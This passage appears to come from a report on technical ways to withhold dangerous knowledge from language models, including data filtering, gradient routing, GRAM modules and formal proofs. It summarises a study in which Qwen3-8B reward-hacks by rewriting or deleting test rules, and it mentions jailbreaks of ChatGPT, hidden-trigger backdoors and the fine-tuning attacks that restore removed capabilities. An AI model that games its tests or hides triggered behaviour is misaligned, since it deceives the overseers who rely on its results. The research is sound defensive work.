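Filtering the pretraining text covers only one stage. The retailer might remove medical text from pretraining and then fine-tune the assistant on old customer chats, some of which discuss which pills help back pain. A web search could also give the assistant medical information. Rathi and Radford note that document filtering does not protect a model from material in its prompt, and they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. They also expect a filtered model to reason at greater length about an unfamiliar subject, which would give a monitoring program more to detect.

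Developers can apply the same filter to their own later training data, but early filtering matters most. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40 per cent of pretraining unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective.

It is harder to prevent someone else from fine-tuning the model. Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. To catch up with an unfiltered model, it needed 13 times as much medical text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. The absolute amounts can still be tiny. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about 100,000 tokens of such articles after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. The smaller amount is about the length of a novel. Pretraining had used about 20 billion tokens.

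Part of that recovery may come from learning the style of medical articles, so it does not prove that the model regained its medical knowledge. Still, it shows that a low compute ratio before fine-tuning does not guarantee that the filter will be hard to undo. Glarou and Jaggi got a stronger effect by adding occasional training steps that deliberately raised the loss on medical text. The 1-billion-parameter model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to recover.

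### The cost of a separate training run

Filtering also gives a model the same set of abilities for all its users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" for this reason. A developer that wants to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory but not to the public has to train two models. Covering every combination of four sensitive subjects would take 16. Anthropic considers this prohibitively expensive for the largest models and has been looking for a way to get the same choice of versions from one training run.

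Experiments are expensive for the same reason. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls changes to pretraining data a potentially powerful way to control what a model can do, but warns that experiments with them can be costly, error-prone and slow. If the retailer finds after pretraining that its filter missed the patient forums, it has to repeat pretraining or settle for a method that works on the finished model.

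Rathi and Radford suggest a cheaper way to produce two versions of a model. The developer pretrains one filtered model for the public, then continues training a copy on the removed text for approved users. They think this would be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. That difference depends partly on the attacker having less text and computing power than the developer. The developer of a closed model can keep both the weights and the removed text private, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the removed text came largely from the public web.

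## The view that a capability should be trained into removable parts

Supporters of removable parts want a single training run to serve both a vetted virology laboratory and the general public. They would let the model learn the dangerous subject but confine that knowledge to a known set of parameters. The developer could then keep those parameters for the laboratory and delete them for everyone else.

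The retailer might find this useful too. If it bought a chain of pharmacies, both businesses could use the same model, with the medical part switched on for the pharmacies and off for the furniture shop.

This idea relies on gradient routing, a technique introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) that lets chosen training data update only chosen parameters. In a talk also called *Gradient Routing*, one of the inventors gave another reason for letting a capability form. A model trained to help with research may also learn to predict how people think. Penalising its correct predictions about people could leave the ability in place and train the model not to show it. "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens," the speaker said.

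### How a mask controls which weights change

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, its gradient is 2, and training lowers the weight. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradients for all the weights by starting from the error in the model's prediction and working back through the layers. In its simplest form, the update is

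> w ← w − η · g

where w is the weight, g is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. Gradient routing adds a mask m, whose value depends on the text the model is training on:

> w ← w − η · m · g

With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight in the example falls by 0.02 if m is 1 and doesn't change if m is 0. The model still uses the weight to make its prediction either way. On a page about scurvy, a developer could set m to 1 for a few designated neurons and to 0 for the rest of the network. The model would use its general knowledge of English to predict the text, but only the designated neurons would change. Deleting them after training would remove what they had learned.

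Cloud and colleagues tested this on a model of 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to be bad at stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the text. They added spare neurons to some layers, routed the forest stories to them during training, and then deleted them. When every forest story had a label, a model trained with those stories filtered out resisted relearning better than the routed model. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

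### Why unlabelled examples drift into the designated part

Routing can beat filtering when labels are missing, which is surprising because both methods treat an unlabelled forest story as ordinary text. Cloud and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect they call absorption.

Suppose labelled medical pages have already trained some designated neurons to help predict drug names. The model then trains on an unlabelled forum post about back pain, with every parameter active and free to change. The designated neurons already help to predict "ibuprofen", so less error remains for the shared weights to correct. The update also tends to strengthen the neurons that helped. Medical knowledge from the post therefore accumulates mostly in the designated neurons, even though no mask restricts the update to them. Filtering creates no designated neurons, so everything the model learns from the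 post goes into the shared weights.

One of their experiments shows how far absorption can spread. They trained a model of 303 million parameters and routed only its predictions of the word "California" into a single channel of its internal activity. After training, the words most closely aligned with that channel also included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Absorption did not occur in an older design called DEMix, which runs either the specialised part or the general part on a given text, but never both. This fits the explanation, since a part that is switched off can't reduce the error on an unlabelled example.

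A test on virology gave a less clear result. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small region of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 nats on hazardous-biology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, then retrained it on two of the biology documents. The loss on biology was still 0.18 nats higher than before the deletion, compared with 0.03 on web text. The region had therefore held some knowledge of virology, but deleting it had initially damaged the whole model.

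### Biology removed from a Wikipedia model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed selective gradient masking, a version that does less damage. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and a block of neurons that processes each token. The researchers set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for the forget domain.

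Training then follows one of three rules, depending on the label:

- On text from the forget domain, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the designated parameters change.
- On text that clearly belongs to the retain domain, the designated parameters are set to zero, so the rest of the network has to manage without them.
- On unlabelled text, everything is active and everything can change.

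The original method blocked the error signal as it passed back through the network, which also distorted the gradients of weights it was supposed to update. Selective gradient masking computes all the gradients normally and discards the unwanted ones just before the update.

Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled each article with one topic, so biology in an article on medicine or farming went unlabelled. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

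The table gives their results as compute ratios, meaning the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same loss. The goal is a low ratio on biology and a high ratio elsewhere.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

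Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and kept almost twice as much of the related subjects. The weak filter kept far more of those subjects and left only slightly more biology, so the better choice depends on how much it matters to remove the last traces of biology. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they used the saved computing to train on extra general text. Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used masking to remove military topics.

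Removal was also hard to reverse. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model's loss on biology, the same amount as the strictly filtered model. That is about two-thirds of the biology text in the whole corpus. A model treated with an unlearning method needed only 13 million tokens. Some of the masked model's resistance came from its being slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that were equally weak on general knowledge, the masked model relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered one at first, and then at about the same rate.

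### How much mislabelled text leaks

To measure the effect of labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained models of up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to be removed. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the designated parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. The ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, which they call leakage, is about 0.7 per cent. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100 per cent, because the model would learn from all of it in the usual way.

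For the largest model, leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent until more than 40 per cent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The researchers found direct signs of absorption when they ran the trained model on Spanish text without masks. Relative to the size of the weights, the gradients were much larger in the designated parameters than in the shared ones.

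These labelling errors were random, so the result would probably be worse in practice. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as dangerous chemistry written in slang. If none of the labelled examples resemble the missed ones, the designated neurons may not help to predict them, and absorption would then not occur. The Wikipedia experiment had realistic errors, but nobody knew how much biology the classifier had missed.

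Another problem is that the masked Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the deletion, which weakens the case for one model with two kinds of user. Its compute ratio on biology was only 0.15, because so few parameters had learned the subject. When Shilov and colleagues set aside more neurons and let biology text change some shared weights, the ratio before deletion rose to 0.70, but the ratio after deletion also rose, from 0.01 to 0.12. These changes made the full version more useful to specialists but the removal less thorough for everyone else.

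### GRAM: modules multiplied by 0 or 1

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to get both versions from one training run. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), came from AE Studio, a software and research company, in collaboration with Anthropic.

In each layer, GRAM keeps the usual block of neurons as a core module and adds a smaller module for each sensitive subject. The output of these modules together is

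> h<sub>out</sub> = m<sub>1</sub>E<sub>1</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + m<sub>2</sub>E<sub>2</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) + … + m<sub>N</sub>E<sub>N</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

where h<sub>in</sub> is the list of numbers entering the modules, E<sub>i</sub> is what module i computes from it, and each m<sub>i</sub> is 0 or 1. The core module E<sub>1</sub> is always on. If E<sub>2</sub> is the virology module, setting m<sub>2</sub> to 0 in every layer removes its contribution entirely. Four sensitive subjects give four switches, and so 16 possible versions of the model.

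During training, each batch of text carries a label that determines which parts of the model predict it and which learn from it. For a batch of virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the batch, while the core and the other shared parameters, such as the attention heads, learn from it with a probability the developer chooses. In the main experiments on real subjects, the shared parameters learned from half of such batches, although Anthropic describes the method as letting only the virology module learn from virology text.

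For a batch of general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. Sometimes training also switches on one randomly chosen sensitive module and updates that too. Otherwise the core would never run alongside the modules on general text, and switching one on later could disrupt the core.

Both probabilities involve a trade-off, which Roland and colleagues measured on children's stories. When the shared parameters never learned from the sensitive topics (probability 0), the compute ratio was 0.88 on topics whose module was on and 0.69 on topics whose module was off. When they always learned from them (probability 1), these ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, so more sharing improved the specialist version but weakened the removal. The other probability mainly affected general text. At 0, the core's ratio was 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. At 1, the core came to depend on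 the modules, and its ratio without them was only 0.79.

### What a compute ratio of 0.41 means

GRAM's results depend on the compute ratio, so its exact definition matters. Roland and colleagues train a baseline model on all the data and record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. They fit a smooth curve L(s) to these measurements, giving the loss after s training steps. The inverse curve, L<sup>−1</sup>, gives the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a particular loss. For a model M and a subject D,

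> CR(M, D) = L<sup>−1</sup>(loss of M on D) / L<sup>−1</sup>(final loss of the baseline on D)

Suppose the baseline's loss on virology follows L(s) = 20/s<sup>1/4</sup>, where s is the number of training steps, and training ends at step 10,000 with a loss of 2.0. A model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.5. The baseline reached that loss at step (20/2.5)<sup>4</sup> = 4,096, so the compute ratio is 4,096/10,000, or about 0.41. The model without the module therefore predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 41 per cent of the way through training. If the model's loss with the module off were 4.0, the ratio would be about 0.06.

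A low ratio therefore measures how well the model predicts text relative to one baseline, not how many virology questions it would get right. The Wikipedia figures also can't be compared directly with GRAM's, because Shilov and colleagues fitted their curve to the final losses of four models of different sizes.

### From children's stories to virology

The first full test of GRAM used two million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four of the topics, including alien encounters and races against a deadline, had their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared one GRAM model of 26 million parameters with five filtered models, one trained on only the 44 general topics and four trained on those plus one extra topic each.

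| | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five training runs | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM, one training run | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt, an unlearning method | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matched the filtered models almost exactly. The table also shows that filtering itself removes little in this setting, because a model that has never read a story about aliens has still read thousands about children, animals and surprises. Removing the topic did visibly change the stories, though. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model wrote about a small glowing alien with the alien module on, and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

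The next test used real subjects. Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp, an uncommon programming language, stood in for a company's private code. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that a model without the virology module wouldn't do badly just because it had never seen a scientific paper.

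GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, both on general text and on the subjects it kept or removed. Virology had a compute ratio of about 0.98 with its module on. To test whether the models could relearn the removed subjects, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each subject, about half a million tokens, repeating them up to 200 times and keeping the best result. GRAM recovered about as little as the filtered models, while fine-tuning undid most of what the unlearning method had achieved.

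Filtering needed five training runs to produce these five versions and GRAM needed one, so GRAM used a fifth of the training compute. The saving would be larger if all 16 combinations were needed. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules together, the model's loss on virology was as low as with the virology module alone, although the model had never trained with all four on.

A simpler method gave the same fivefold saving. It trains one model on filtered text, freezes it, and fine-tunes a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. This matched GRAM in the main test, but GRAM did better in two others. Adapters interfered with one another when several were used together, and they had no advantage over filtering when labels were missing. With half the labels removed from the training text of a 400-million-parameter model, the average ratio on removed subjects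 was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

This is the best argument for routing over filtering, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But which labels were missing did not depend on how hard a text was to recognise, and Roland and colleagues list non-random labelling errors as a topic for future work.

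### Larger models and a shrinking adversary

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text and kept the text on sensitive subjects at 1 per cent of the general text. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, and so did the ratio after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that small models learn mostly general language, which helps with every subject, while large ones also learn specialised facts that general text can't supply.

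The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model did better than expected on virology with the module on. The researchers attribute this to changing how they added up gradients at that size without adjusting a setting that gave the module extra virology text. They trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, so the trend is least certain at those sizes, which matter most.

Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The ratio falls because the baseline improves even faster. This is encouraging for a developer who wants the gap between the public and specialist versions to grow with scale. It is much less useful for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a danger threshold concerns what the model can do, and a 5-billion-parameter model without its virology module predicts virology better than a 50-million-parameter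 model without one.

The resistance to fine-tuning has a similar problem. The simulated attacker had the same 512 passages per subject at every model size. This equalled about a fifth of the virology text in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2 per cent of that in the largest model's. Some of the improvement with scale therefore comes from the attacker getting weaker relative to the model. Roland and colleagues say that the budget represents a limited adversary, and that substantially more data or computing should partly restore the capability even in a filtered model. The budget of half a million tokens is roughly the length of five novels, and anyone with access to a public archive of virology papers could collect far more.

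### Routing an unwanted behaviour

Cloud and colleagues also tried gradient routing in reinforcement learning, but only with a small network that learned to move around a five-by-five grid. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to the reinforcement learning of language models. They targeted reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend, such as by rewriting a test so that wrong code passes.

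Developers can penalise the cheating that a monitor detects, but the penalty pushes the model toward the kinds of cheating that the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues instead use the monitor only to decide which parameters learn from each answer. They freeze an existing model and add two sets of neurons. Flagged answers update only one set, and all other answers update both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged answers. They also do some training with the remaining set alone, usually on tasks where cheating is impossible.

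The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return its solution and the code that tested it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting a rule from the test, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped using that trick but deleted a rule from the test in about 26 per cent of its answers. With routing, it used the first trick in up to 38 per cent of its answers during training, but cheating of every kind fell almost to zero after the removable part was deleted. Its success rate on honest puzzles was then about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

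Absorption may not be the reason. The undetected tricks never became common in this experiment, probably because the model was already earning its reward with the detected one. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and their exploratory tests on small models did not show the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the finished model never did, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered records each cheated on about 30 per cent. This result came from a single training run, and the methods differed much less without the prompt.

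Both results concern what a model tends to do. The original 32-billion-parameter model could already cheat, and its weights remained unchanged alongside the added neurons. Deleting the remaining set of added neurons as well would restore the original model. Routing during later training can keep a new behaviour out of the deployed model, but it can't remove an ability the model learned in pretraining.

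### What remains unproved

The shared parameters are the main worry when claiming that a capability is absent, because GRAM deliberately lets them learn from some of the dangerous text. Its scores on removed subjects are close to those of filtered models, so the average leakage appears small, but an average can hide a few well-learned facts. Roland and colleagues measured only next-token loss. Nobody has yet tested one of these models on virology questions with the module on and then off.

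Some abilities may not belong to any one module. The cybersecurity module in the 800-million-parameter model learned from research papers, while the core learned from 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary computer code. A model good at finding faults in code might be able to attack a network without having read a paper on the subject. Other tasks may need two sensitive subjects at once, but the test with all four modules on measured each subject separately. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing can isolate a narrower part of biology than a filter could, but they accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it.

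Evaluators also have more work, because 16 switch settings give 16 models whose abilities may differ. A developer who offers all of them needs evidence about each one. The method does not cover dangers that nobody thought to make a module for.

A model might also work out or look up what its missing module would have contained. A reader commenting on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could do this. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering, and that a developer who runs the model can watch for someone feeding it large amounts of virology. Relearning the subject from a prompt would also take an attacker more effort than using a model that already knew it.

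Nobody can do that monitoring for an open-weight model, but its developer could delete the sensitive modules before release. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named this research as a promising way to make such models safer in a statement Anthropic published in July 2026. In the same statement, he still calls for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

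Scale is the largest gap in the evidence. The biggest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, far fewer than the most advanced models, and it never went through the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. They also expect that using GRAM in a production system would take significant effort. Anthropic has not used it in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

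## The view that only a mathematical proof gives a guarantee

Tests of finished models, filters and removable modules all rely on samples. Some researchers therefore argue that only a mathematical proof gives a guarantee, because a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. If a programmer proves that the retailer's checkout software never charges a negative price, no combination of vouchers will make it do so.

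Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this view at length in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They compare AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers understood the theory better. RESI, an institute founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, likewise wants developers to specify safety properties in advance and analyse the guarantees before deployment. A planted behaviour can even be provably hard to detect for anyone who does not know its trigger.

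### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues want a guarantee with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, in a form that others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose the retailer uses a robot to move wardrobes around its warehouse. The world model might describe how quickly the robot brakes and how fast people walk. The specification might be that the moving robot never comes within a metre of a person. The verifier proves that the robot's control program keeps that distance in every situation the world model allows.

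If the world model assumes that people only walk, the proof no longer applies when somebody runs. Dalrymple and colleagues would include uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property that holds in the model for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37 per cent.

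Their definition also accepts a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure when a full proof isn't feasible. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and automated search for inputs that cause failures at level 4. They want at least level 8, where the evaluator can calculate how much of the space of possible inputs remains unchecked. Statistical bounds computed from trials without failures don't meet this standard, because they hold only if future prompts resemble the test prompts.

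The verifier can check each output, such as a delivery plan or a piece of code, before anyone uses it, without examining the AI system itself. Such checks could make a system safe to use in a particular job even if it had dangerous abilities, so they would not support an inability argument.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024, with Dalrymple as the first programme director. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives its budget as £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

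General-purpose models then improved faster than ARIA had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that many abilities the programme had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building proof tools. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA accepts that this has proved wrong.

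The programme runs until the end of 2027 and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Eight projects, sharing £22 million, are testing whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Formally verified software has already withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, in a project run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Ammann lists possible applications from operating systems to vaccine supply chains, but none involves a proof about what a chat model can tell its users.

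### What the proof would have to say

Let M(x) be the model's answer to a prompt x, and let H be the set of all harmful exchanges, each consisting of a prompt and an answer. The guarantee would be

> (x, M(x)) ∉ H for every prompt x

The statement is short, but nobody can write down H, because the same text can be harmless in one situation and harmful in another. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant whether four is too many, and it replies, "No, four is fine." The reply is harmless if the customer means shelf brackets, but if they mean tablets, the harm depends on the drug, their weight and what else they have taken. The harm from information about weapons also depends on the reader's skills, equipment and existing knowledge, since an expert may be missing only one fact that a beginner couldn't use.

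Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They say a rule against harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. A rule against advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. A simpler substitute, such as a ban on drug names, is easy to state, but such substitutes tend to fail once a system optimises for them. For example, the chatbot could obey the ban and still recommend a drug by describing it as "the white tablets in the blue box".

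Another option is to use a second model to define the behavior. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest that "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs. The retailer could define medical advice in the same way. But a proof would then show only that the second model never classifies an output as medical advice, and the second model can be wrong.

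Proofs have become much easier to produce, but there is no exact statement of "this model cannot help build a weapon" for an AI to prove. The Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of approximation, had had an exact statement for more than twenty years when OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October 2026, with a version that a computer can check (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). Ammann points out that as proofs get larger, trust in them depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict, but someone still has to decide which one captures what people mean by harm.

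Making proofs easier to produce helps most where the specification is easy to write. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A list of forbidden genetic sequences is a precise specification, and the proof would hold no matter what the synthesizer's user had learned from a chat model. It would protect against one use of the model's knowledge but would not show that the model lacked that knowledge.

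### Rice's theorem and the number of possible prompts

Even with a perfect specification, someone would have to show that the model meets it. People sometimes argue that Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, makes this impossible. According to the theorem, no single procedure can decide for every program whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

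Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory that may run forever. A language model has a finite number of weights and a maximum prompt length, and each run of the network ends after a fixed number of operations. If the length of its answers is also limited, a computer could in principle try every prompt, so the theorem does not rule out a complete check. It becomes relevant when a model has unlimited external memory and can run indefinitely. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every such system, and someone might still find a proof about a particular one.

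The real obstacle is the number of prompts. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which gives about 2.3 billion possible prompts of two tokens. Wu and Hilton ran more samples than that for each model and type of prompt. There are 112 trillion prompts of three tokens, and for 20 tokens, roughly the length of a sentence, the number is

> 48,262<sup>20</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>93</sup>

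There are far more possible prompts than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe, so a practical proof has to cover enormous numbers of prompts at once by reasoning about the model's internal workings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that existing methods for exact checks scale poorly to a transformer's attention layers. Its method certifies behaviour in a small region around a single input, and the deepest model in its multi-layer tests was a synthetic one with four layers.

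### Proofs about a model that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved results about tiny transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so they could check every one. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent, and the check took about 140 trillion operations per model. They could not feasibly check every input for sequences longer than four numbers.

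They then looked for a shorter proof by working out how the models find the answer. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can therefore examine only sequences with at most three different numbers and use the worst of them to limit the errors on all the others. This proof took about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input would take, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent on average across the models. A shorter proof, with about 2 million operations, guaranteed only 70 per cent.

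The guarantees weaken because parts of each network look like noise. If nobody knows how the noise in different parts combines, the proof has to cover the worst combination. As more parts interact, this worst case can grow until the proof guarantees nothing, even if the actual noise is small.

Guaranteeing that a model lacks a capability requires a proof that it is bad at a task, but Gross and colleagues proved that their models are good at one. Their approach works for any formally defined score, so it could in principle put an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, though only on average. An attacker needs only one input that fails, and a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

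Later researchers extended the method to models that do modular addition and related algebra. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing each proof by hand as the main bottleneck for larger models. AI systems that write proofs might remove that bottleneck, but they could not find a short proof if the network's structure does not permit one. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that these methods still work only on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) has the narrower aim of checking claims about individual circuits.

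The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that studies how to explain networks mathematically, is still far from explaining a language model. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest model that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers. They have put substantial effort into a 432-parameter model that does the same for ten numbers, but still don't fully understand it.

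### Estimates of very rare outputs

ARC also tries to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to appear in testing, which falls short of proof. Wu and Hilton did this for transformers with one, two and four layers. They chose a target token and estimated how often a random prompt would make the model rank it first. The true rates, measured with billions of samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no examples.

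One approach, importance sampling, searches for prompts that produce the target and then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. The other, activation extrapolation, records the network's internal activity on ordinary prompts and estimates how often it would reach the region that produces the target. The better of its two versions splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method is valid only if the two parts are independent, which they may not be.

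Importance sampling gave better estimates, but it requires finding prompts that produce the output. Wu and Hilton describe a hypothetical model that outputs a cryptographic scramble of its prompt. Nobody could find a prompt that gives a chosen output, yet it would be easy to calculate how rare that output is. Someone claiming that a capability is absent is in a similar position, because the search for a successful prompt has already failed. Activation extrapolation may therefore matter more for such claims, even though it did worse in this experiment.

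Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tried to improve on an earlier method by dividing a rare event into stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates also count for much more in a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because an underestimate could lead evaluators to clear a dangerous model.

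Since 2025, ARC has aimed to outperform random sampling at predicting what networks will do, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues achieved this for simple networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Without running any examples, they calculate how the average, spread and finer statistics of the network's activity change from layer to layer. In some cases this outperformed sampling by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage grew as the event being predicted became rarer.

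These networks were untrained, however, and training creates the structure that makes a model hard to analyse. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on the trained 432-parameter model. The transformer experiments also covered only single-token outputs and prompts whose tokens were chosen independently. Weapons advice takes many tokens, and an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

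### Predicting the model's next token

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a direct test of how well developers understand a model. A government would supply new prompts, and the developers would have to predict the model's next-token probabilities without running it. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", they might predict 4 per cent for "unlocked" and 1.5 per cent for "achieved". They could use another AI system to help only if they could predict that system equally well. To pass, they would have to keep their average error below a fixed limit. Turner thought that without serious effort developers would probably fail the test even on a two-layer model with 6.3 million parameters.

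Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that good predictions on prompts a government can test might not hold in the cases that matter. A model might misbehave only when its prompt contains the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor, and no test could include that prompt. Hubinger also argued that developers could predict a very capable model's behavior by treating it as a nearly perfect predictor of web text, without knowing how it works inside. Another critic suggested that a developer could cheat by training a model to act simple unless a prompt began with a secret string.

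Turner replied that precise enough predictions would probably require real knowledge of the model's circuits, but accepted that passing the test would not be enough to call a model safe. Turner kept the test as one of several possible tests, then withdrew the proposal in 2024 for a different reason. The test also relies on average error, so it has the same weakness as next-token loss.

### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

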